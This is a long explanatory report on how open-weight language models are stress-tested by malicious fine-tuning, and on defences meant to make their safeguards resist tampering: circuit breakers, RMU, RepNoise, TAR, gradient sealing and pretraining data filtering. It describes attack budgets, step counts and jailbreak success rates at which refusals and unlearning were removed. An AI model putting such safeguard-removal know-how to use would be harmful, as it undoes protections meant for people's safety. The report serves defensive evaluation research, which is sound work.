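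The team tried other ways of getting more out of the model. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and it had gpt-oss generate several possible next steps and choose among them. No method added more than four percentage points. The team then estimated how far an attacker could get through persistence alone by fitting a curve to the results:

percentage solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

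Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how alike the attempts are. If they were independent, α would be 1; a lower value means each new attempt adds less, because the model tends to fail on the same challenges again. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

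### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods and results rather than repeat the fine-tuning, which it considered too resource-intensive. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six of them as high urgency. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight.

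Some of the changes made the test considerably stronger. METR wanted the model to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the exercises in finding procedural errors. METR also asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench in response to the same concern. Another request was to separate the questions a model failed because it refused from those it failed because it didn't know the answer. Without that separation, the long-form result would be hard to interpret.

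The most serious disagreement was over the threshold for rating a model as High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that its determinations are holistic. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the numbers, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR classed the recommendation as only partially addressed. The retrained model scored 28 per cent on ProtocolQA, but outsiders can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

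METR also proposed one mitigation, which it marked as low priority and OpenAI did not adopt. Neither METR nor the model card identifies the mitigation. The model card omits it because it lists only the highly urgent proposals that OpenAI rejected. METR explains that an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers had included mitigations, but the final scope covered only additional tests and better ways to draw out dangerous abilities.

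OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the draft and published versions of the paper in relation to the request for clear thresholds, a point on which METR and OpenAI still disagreed.

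The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the experiment seriously and improved it in response to criticism, but the review isn't a replication. OpenAI kept the retrained weights private and described its training only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders must rely on OpenAI for most of the results.

### Stronger attackers, later tools and other harms

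OpenAI's paper calls its estimate a worst case, but the model card says the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better tools or techniques could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short of a worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking exercises, for example, included plenty of cryptography but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The software around the model was also simple, and other researchers had done better by dividing a long task among several cooperating copies of a model.

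A richer attacker could pretrain the model further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues did not do this and instead added skills through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that restoring the filtered knowledge might make the model more dangerous. METR raised the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result, which someone else then adapts for harm. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded this case, in which only the last person needs to intend harm.

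OpenAI's best reply is that its researchers were unusually strong stand-ins for an attacker. They had the company's own training system, in-house data and a large computing budget, and building some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Extra biology training raised scores only slightly, which supports this reply. If scores had still been climbing steeply when the team stopped, it would be much more plausible that a better-funded group could go much further.

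The risk from later tools is harder to rule out, because an attacker can combine the gpt-oss weights with search systems, laboratory software or training methods that did not exist in 2025. But anyone with such tools will probably use them with a newer and more capable open model, so this may be more of a problem for later releases than for gpt-oss.

The tests measure the risk of real harm only indirectly. Most consist of harmless questions about steps that would be difficult for someone making a weapon, and OpenAI did not have novices attempt any laboratory work with the model's help. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks a necessary skill, but estimating the probability of harm from a high score would take much more evidence. Some of the margins of error are also several points wide, which makes close comparisons with o3 or other open models uncertain.

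OpenAI applied the full procedure in only two of its framework's three categories. For the third, self-improvement, it tested the released model and a version without refusals but did no specialised training. OpenAI said gpt-oss was far below the High threshold in this area and had already been trained on many software and research tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to change the result. On a test of reproducing real code changes by OpenAI's engineers, gpt-oss scored within two points of o4-mini and showed no sign of unexpected strength.

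The four main tests in the biology and chemistry category are all about biology. The framework's three categories don't include fraud, harassment and other everyday harms. For these, OpenAI relied on its ordinary refusal tests, which cover only the model as released.

MFT also measures only the risks of releasing a model, so it can't determine how much risk would be worth accepting for the benefits. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that "far more good than bad" would come from gpt-oss and gave medicine as an example. Some evidence supports that example. On HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 per cent and o3 scored 59.8. A hospital with poor internet access or strict privacy rules could run the open model on its own machines.

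### Since August 2025

The MFT scores compare one model with its competitors in August 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since then, especially in hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise that August. By December, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had reached 76 per cent, according to GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance*. OpenAI attributed part of its models' improvement in hacking to their working for longer without help. General weaknesses, such as giving up too early and managing time badly, had held gpt-oss back. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix such weaknesses, whether or not anyone trains the model to hack.

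In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance (Wu, 2026, *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). OpenAI limited access to some of the model's advanced hacking abilities.

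Models have also advanced in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that this hosted model scored about 54 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test. SecureBio ran an earlier version of the test on gpt-oss, and human experts averaged 22 per cent on that version.

Open-weight models have advanced too. DeepSeek had released V4-Pro by 2026, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, has about seven times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the finding that gpt-oss resembled the open models of mid-2025 is very weak evidence of how dangerous these newer models are, so each needs its own worst-case evaluation.

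OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of open-weight guard models built on gpt-oss. The technical report on these models says it covers their capabilities and baseline safety evaluations, with the original gpt-oss models as the comparison. That description does not mention a new round of MFT. A repeat would probably have added little, since OpenAI had already tested and published the weights the guard models were built from. That reasoning would not apply to a more capable general-purpose model, but OpenAI listed no open-weight model among its releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026.

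Wallace and colleagues did not expect gpt-oss's result to hold for later models. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. A developer whose model failed the test would then need another way to release it safely. One possibility they named was to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

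## The academic proposal: train the weights to resist tampering

Academic researchers were already working on that possibility, through tamper-resistant training, when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

Researchers hope to make removing a model's safeguards cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200, while the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 million to rent. If a safeguard closed that gap, open release would be far safer than it is now, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from downloading the model, while everyone else could still run it privately, study it and adapt it.

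Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, don't try to stop attackers who can spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because those attackers could build a model with no safeguards at all. They also see a legal benefit for developers in tamper resistance. Tort law requires companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a developer may fall short of that if anyone can easily adapt its model for serious crime.

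A safeguard also has to leave the model useful, since overwriting the weights with noise would defeat every attacker. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a successful defence. An attack should take more training steps than the attacker can run. The defended model should do ordinary tasks about as well as before. The defence should hold against harmful data that the defender never saw. People should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

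### Redirecting the model's internal activations

Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, were a defence against jailbreaks. There are endless ways to word a jailbreak, but a harmful answer depends on similar internal activations whichever prompt led to it. Zou and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to change those activations. They use one set of harmful texts and one set of ordinary conversations, and minimise this loss (the quantity that training tries to make small):

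L = c_s · max(0, cos(r₀(x_s), r(x_s))) + c_r · ‖r₀(x_r) − r(x_r)‖

Here x_s is a harmful text, x_r is an ordinary one, r₀ is the original model's activations, and r is the activations of the model in training. The function cos is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and the "max" stops the push once they are at right angles to it. The second term is the distance between the old and new activations on ordinary text, which should stay small. The multipliers c_s and c_r shift the emphasis from the first term to the second during training. If the method works, a model that begins a harmful answer soon starts producing nonsense.

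RMU uses a similar idea for unlearning, which means removing knowledge that a model already has. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which calls it CUT in one version; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives both names. The benchmark itself has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, so that publishing the test doesn't help anyone build a weapon. In its RMU form, the loss is roughly:

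L = ‖r(x_f) − a·u‖² + w·‖r(x_r) − r₀(x_r)‖²

The text to forget is x_f, which for biology comes from relevant research papers. The direction u is random and stays fixed throughout training, and a is a large constant. The first term pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target. The second term, weighted by w, again protects ordinary text. The CUT version instead pushes activations in a more specific direction, from those for "You are an expert at" a subject towards those for "You are a novice at" it.

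Both formulas describe the model at the moment of release. Neither has a term for what happens when someone trains the model further.

Rosati and colleagues designed representation noising, or RepNoise, with further training in mind. They treat fine-tuning as a path from the released weights to a harmful set of weights, and ask which starting point makes that path least likely. Under a simplified model of training, the answer is weights whose activations carry as little information as possible about harmful inputs. Their loss has three parts:

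L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The first part, ℓ_stability, is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text. The second, ℓ_noise, measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The third, ℓ_ascent, is the prediction error on harmful text, and the minus sign means training increases it. The constants α and β set the balance among the three parts.

The noise has to reach deep into the network. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence training, the defence failed completely. Keeping the layers near the output fixed made little difference in most tests. This fits the explanation that ordinary refusal training is easy to remove because it is shallow.

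### TAR: simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), addresses the threat of further training most directly. It simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the released weights to make those attacks less effective.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this first stage ties the activations for hazardous text to random vectors, much as RMU does. The second stage then solves this problem:

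minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. E is the average over a collection of simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when an attack has succeeded. L_retain, which protects general ability, combines the prediction error on ordinary text with the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had after the first stage. The two λs are coefficients, which Tamirisa and colleagues set to 4 and 1 for biology.

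For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative of entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, and entropy is highest when the model gives them all the same probability. Minimising L_TR keeps the attacked model's predictions about hazardous text almost random throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results with entropy than with the more obvious choice of maximising the attacker's prediction error. That error shot up for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back to a low level. For refusals, TAR uses a different loss, which is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

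Working out exactly how a small change to θ would affect the model many fine-tuning steps later would take an extremely large amount of computation. TAR approximates this by calculating the best adjustment for the attacked weights and applying it to the starting weights.

### The cost of one TAR step

Most of the computation in training goes into gradients, which determine how much each weight should change. Computing a gradient means running a batch of text through the model and then working backwards through every layer. In its simplest form, ordinary fine-tuning computes one gradient for each update to the weights.

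Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of K = 64 steps. They didn't need to calculate L_TR after every step and gave every fourth step as an example. With those settings, one update to the released weights goes as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. This takes 64 gradients.
2. At every fourth step of that attack, calculate L_TR on separate hazardous text and find its gradient. This takes 16 more.
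3. Return to the starting weights and compute the gradient of L_retain on ordinary text. This takes one.
4. Combine the results from steps 2 and 3 and update the starting weights once.

Each update takes 81 gradients, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. The general formula is K + K/s + 1, where s is the number of attack steps between calculations of L_TR. TAR made 750 updates for hazardous knowledge, for a total of 60,750 gradients.

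TAR already saves compute by treating each point along a single 64-step attack as if it were a separate, shorter attack. Running separate attacks of every length from one step to 64 would take 2,080 gradients for the attacks alone.

The ratio of 81 to one is the same for a model of any size, but each gradient takes more computation on a larger model. For a standard model, the computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the same run would take about nine times as much at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, so each gradient would take about five times as much computation as for an 8-billion-parameter model.

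Memory is a bigger problem, because the computers have to hold all 816 billion parameters, the attacked copy, the accumulated gradients and the records that the training software keeps for each weight. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 chips for an 8-billion-parameter model and still had to move some of this data off the chips during the simulated attacks. At the same ratio, Muse Spark Open would need about 800 chips.

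Getting 800 chips would be hard for a university lab but not for Meta. TAR also needs little compute compared with pretraining. If each gradient used 64 passages of 256 tokens, about as many as in the simulated attacks on one of the biology datasets, the whole TAR run would process about a billion tokens, compared with the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

It is unclear how much more compute this training would need to resist stronger attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks during training made the model resist longer attacks afterwards. Simulating 64 steps gave fairly consistent protection for 500 steps, roughly eight times as many. If that ratio held, protection against 50,000 steps would require simulating about 6,400, and each update would take about 8,000 gradients. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds that far, and the approximation in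 TAR may get worse as the attacked weights move further from the starting point.

### What the original papers reported

The table gives each method's main results as its developers reported them. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On both MMLU and WMDP, random guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Method | Model size | Test | Reported result | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
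| Circuit breakers | 7 and 8 billion parameters | Jailbreaks, without fine-tuning | Harmful compliance by the 8-billion model fell from 38% to 4% on average | Less than 1% |
| RMU (CUT version) | 7 and 34 billion | WMDP biology questions, before any attack | Accuracy fell from 66% to 29% for the smaller model and from 76% to 31% for the larger | 1.5 points on MMLU for the smaller model, 3.9 for the larger |
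| RepNoise | 7 billion (main test) | Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Harmfulness of 0.12 after the strongest attack shown, against 0.73 without the defence | About one point on MMLU |
| TAR | 8 billion | 26 biology fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each | Average biology accuracy of 35% after attack, against 70.5% without the defence | 12.6 points on MMLU |

Fine-tuning removes the protection of circuit breakers, which otherwise look like the best trade-off. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 1.4 per cent to an average of 84.8 per cent. For the same model with only its ordinary refusal training, the average after fine-tuning was 72.5 per cent. Adding circuit breakers took 20 minutes of training on one chip, and the defence also worked against attacks that manipulate a model's activations directly. The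 defended Llama model refused 6.2 per cent of harmless requests, up from 2.2 per cent without the defence.

RMU did little better in their tests. After fine-tuning, a Llama model treated with RMU answered 65 per cent of the biology questions correctly, about six points below the untreated model. Most of the knowledge RMU seemed to have removed was recoverable.

Rosati and colleagues warned that an attacker who searched thoroughly for good training settings could still defeat RepNoise. The defence could also fail against a different collection of harmful questions from the one used to train it. This second weakness is serious because a developer can't know what data an attacker will use.

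TAR gave the strongest result for knowledge, but also the largest loss of general ability. Averaged over biology, chemistry and hacking, the defended models lost 10.6 points on MMLU. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each subject, so their results don't show how much ability one model would lose if protected in all three. TAR was much weaker for refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64 per cent of the time, less than nine points below the rate for ordinary refusal training. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the original.

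TAR allowed some harmless fine-tuning. Training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two. But fine-tuning on data that includes protected material can damage the model's general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but it could also affect a vaccine developer whose own documents contain such material.

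### What independent tests found

Other researchers have since broken several of these defences, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes the point more generally.

TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, revised their results after an outside test by Qi and colleagues. The test showed that the first version had an unexpected weakness to certain prompts, and that its resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the first problem to hazardous text in their supposedly ordinary training data and retrained the models. They also found a software fault that had made their attacks less varied than they intended. In the corrected results, protection held fairly consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 it still depended on the order of the attack data.

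A review by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Those that lasted longest tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Part of the difficulty is that each team had chosen its own attacks and measures. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed this by running the same attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences, including circuit breakers and TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' developers had published, so they couldn't have weakened a defence by rebuilding it badly.

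The researchers used nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data in different ways, and one altered its internal activations without changing its weights. The other two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to measure how much protection an ordinary user might remove by accident. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 different settings and kept the most damaging. This is a big improvement on testing a few fixed settings, because a real attacker can also keep trying until something works.

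Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This rule excludes attacks that make a model agree to everything but leave it too damaged to be useful. One unrestricted attack cut the MMLU-Pro score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 59 to 18 per cent.

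All 21 models failed. At least one attack on each raised harmfulness above 0.74 while keeping general ability within the limit. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, the worst attack raised harmfulness to between 0.86 and 0.90.

TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Around eight points of that loss came from answers that were not in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR may therefore seem safer partly because its answers are worse, since vague or unconvincing answers score lower on StrongREJECT.

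CRL, a newer defence related to circuit breakers, preserved general ability. It reduced the average harm from accidental tampering from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against deliberate attacks, where the average was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. On the two instruction-tuned models, four of the defences left average harmfulness under deliberate attack within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others ruined the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and attackers could still make those models harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

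The published settings may not have been the best ones for these models, so the team also tuned two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. With Booster, harmfulness after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but the results on other models were less impressive. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every model and setting.

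This is strong evidence that current defences can't keep a model refusing harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about methods that remove knowledge, because Hossain and colleagues measured how models respond to harmful requests and did not focus on such methods. TAR's best results were on hazardous knowledge, and they remain more promising than its results on refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Neither had an added defence, so the tests don't show whether a defence would work better or worse at that scale.

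### The case for slowing attackers down

Defenders of tamper resistance can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Someone acting on impulse may give up if the first attempt at fine-tuning produces nonsense. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers will eventually get around tamper resistance, and recommend it as a supplement to other protections.

If the first team to defeat a safeguard shares the altered model, nobody else has to repeat the work. A safeguard that takes modest effort to defeat therefore gives the most protection when the dangerous model is too sensitive to share openly, or when sites such as Hugging Face remove it quickly.

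Fine-tuning is also still cheap. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Making an attack ten times as expensive would matter little if it then cost a few hundred dollars. Data could be a bigger obstacle than computing, because good training material on a dangerous subject may be hard to find, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier that would be.

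The argument is stronger for accidental damage. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service records isn't trying to remove its safeguards and won't search through dozens of settings to find a way. CRL gave some protection in this situation without a large loss of ability. Defences that resist weak attacks may also be useful on hosted fine-tuning services, where the provider can limit the number of steps and screen the data. Both uses are worthwhile but fall well short of the original hope for open weights.

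Another reply is that developers of defences can learn from each failure. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found a type of attack that broke it. After they added that type to the simulations, the average biology score following such an attack fell from about 59 per cent to 30. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 45 to 35 per cent. TAR can therefore be repaired, but its protection depends on which attacks its developers have thought of. Attackers can look for new ones after release, when it is too late for a repair.

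### Newer methods: sealing the gradients

Some newer methods try to avoid this dependence by changing how the model responds to training in general. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They argue that methods such as RMU fail after release because those methods change a model's answers but leave it just as able to learn. They call their alternative preemptive unlearning because it is meant to stop a model from acquiring a forbidden ability later, whether or not it has that ability now.

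Their argument starts from a single step of an attack. They show that, under certain assumptions, the increase in forbidden ability is at most about:

η · L_F · ‖Π g‖

The attacker's training step has size η and uses the gradient g. The operator Π keeps only the part of g that affects the forbidden ability, and L_F is a limit on how quickly that ability can change as the weights change. A developer can't control the attacker's step size but may be able to shrink ‖Π g‖. If ‖Π g‖ were zero, the step would produce almost no gain, however good the attacker's data was.

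Gradient sealing tries to do this using a feature of many language models. Each layer in these models contains units that pass a signal on when their input is positive, which lets training adjust the weights behind them. When a unit's input is strongly negative, it passes on almost no signal, and almost no gradient flows back through it. Li and colleagues first train a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and note which units' inputs rise the most. They then train the original model so that forbidden material makes those units' inputs strongly negative. Other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and protect ordinary ability.

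This looks much cheaper than TAR, because the developer simulates forbidden training on a disposable copy first instead of repeating it for every update.

Li and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the method on a model with 2 billion parameters, using facts about invented authors as the forbidden subject. After RMU, the model scored 0.032 for reproducing those facts. Further training on different facts about the same authors raised the score to 0.257. The units that changed most in the disposable copy also tended to change most in the simulated attack. When the researchers blocked learning in the 10 per cent of units they had identified as most sensitive, the attack gained 24 per cent less.

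That result supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the gain remained. The researchers also controlled the attacker's training in that experiment, which a developer can't do after release. They report that the complete method resists tampering better than older unlearning methods on WMDP and on the invented authors, in several families of models. However, the mathematical argument covers only one small training step. A real attack takes hundreds or thousands, and units that were shut at the start may open again along the way. Earlier defences also did well in their developers' own tests, so a separate team needs to try to break gradient sealing.

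### What success would look like for current models

Li and colleagues formally define when a defence succeeds. A developer first chooses which attacks the defence should withstand, then sets a maximum for the forbidden ability and a minimum for general usefulness. The defence succeeds if none of these attacks raises the forbidden ability above the maximum while keeping general usefulness above the minimum. The defended model must also lose no more than a set amount of general ability before release.

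A defence that withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning could meet this definition if the developer chose only short attacks. For open weights, the budget should reflect what real attackers can spend. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when they tested gpt-oss, and developers should test a defence for a similar model against the same kind of attacker. Achieving the full hope would make tampering with gpt-oss-120b cost about $4 million. Even 1 per cent of that, $40,000, would stop most hobbyists but not a well-funded group.

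Tamper-resistance training should lower a model's general ability by no more than a point or two, because businesses choose between models on small differences in performance. A loss like TAR's would make a new model look like one from the previous generation. The training would also have to protect a single model in every dangerous subject at once, while leaving it easy to fine-tune for harmless work in neighbouring subjects such as medicine.

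OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning suggests a good way to test these defences. A developer could make two copies of a large model, one with the defence and one without, and give both to an independent team with the same budget for each. The team would make each copy as dangerous as it could, and compare their scores after spending $100, $10,000 and $1 million. The defence would be valuable if the defended copy remained far behind at every budget. If its score caught up after a few hundred dollars, the defence wouldn't be worth much, however well it had done against a fixed list of attacks.

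No published defence comes close to passing such a test. TAR's main results are for a model with 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, running the defence for longer, or starting it during pretraining. They also suggest that training applied after pretraining may never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. One reason to start earlier is that models that never saw the dangerous material in pretraining have resisted fine-tuning for much longer.

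## The data-filtering proposal: keep dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker can recover it with little fine-tuning. If the developer kept a subject out of the pretraining data, the attacker has to teach the model that subject, which takes suitable texts and much more training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this argument by training language models from scratch with and without text relevant to biological weapons. The argument applies to precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not to habits such as toxic language or willingness to help with a crime, which require no particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues checked this on two small models from another team, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. Fine-tuning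 made the filtered model comply with harmful requests almost as easily as the other model, and a few examples in the prompt worked even better on it.

### A word list and a classifier

The team came from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. As a stand-in for weapons knowledge, it used the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark that introduced RMU, together with a collection of published papers on the same subjects. Its filter had two stages:

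1. **Blocklist.** A language model read 15,231 of the papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in everyday text. The team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A document containing at least two of them went on to the second stage. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents did not, and a simple word search was enough to clear them.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team set the cut-off at about 1 per cent, so the filter removed a document even when the classifier thought it was probably harmless.

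Building the classifier and running both stages on all the training data added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train a model.

For both of the main filtered models, the team removed every pretraining document the blocklist caught, 8.4 per cent of the total, without using the classifier. For mid-training, the "strong" filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.4 per cent of documents. The "weak" filter used both the blocklist and the classifier, removed 5 per cent, and replaced them with biology documents that the classifier had approved.

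The blocklist alone is imprecise. In one test, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", so an ordinary article about vaccines could easily contain two of them.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team repeated some of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount of text. One training run took 128 Nvidia H100 chips about five days, which would cost roughly $63,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

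### What the filtered models knew

WMDP was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent, and three language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a second version in which they give the model no list of options and check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

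The table gives scores as percentages. Guessing would score 25 on the first three tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, no options shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when questions came without a list of possible answers, but when the answers were listed, the weak filter removed only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from skill at taking tests, but the filtered models probably also kept some relevant knowledge.

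The test could also have understated the filtered model's knowledge of biology, because the filter might have removed so many exam-style documents that the model was unused to the format. To check this, the team trained both the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises in other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biothreat questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

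These questions test factual knowledge, but not whether a model can plan an experiment, use tools or work out why a procedure failed, which was the hardest part of biology for gpt-oss. The models were also weak even without filtering. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions, 22 points above the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training once their baseline reached 50 per cent on the original WMDP test, to save money for the filtering experiments. Their results show that filtering can keep a modest amount of factual knowledge out of a model, but not how well it would work on a model that would otherwise learn much more.

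### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the papers about biothreats. It ran four attacks, two that adjusted all the weights and two that used LoRA, each for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, the team applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, both alone and combined with a method that trains a model while an adversary disturbs its activations. It left out TAR, which it considered too expensive and delicate.

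The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with those added defences, and were still resistant when the attacks ended. The earlier attacks on biology safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues could compare ran for at most 3,000 steps, and most ran for no more than 1,600. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss may have been longer, but the company didn't publish the number of steps.

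Filtering did even better against accidental damage. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breakers soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biothreat scores did not change. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own unrelated documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by mistake.

A run of 10,000 steps is short compared with what an attacker can afford. It used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the model's original training, with a similar amount of computation per token. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, which is a stronger claim than O'Brien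 and colleagues' result supports. But even an attack ten times as long would cost only about $500 in computing, and OpenAI planned for an attacker with millions of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly run it for thousands more. They place more weight on the difficulty of finding good training texts. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, so they infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

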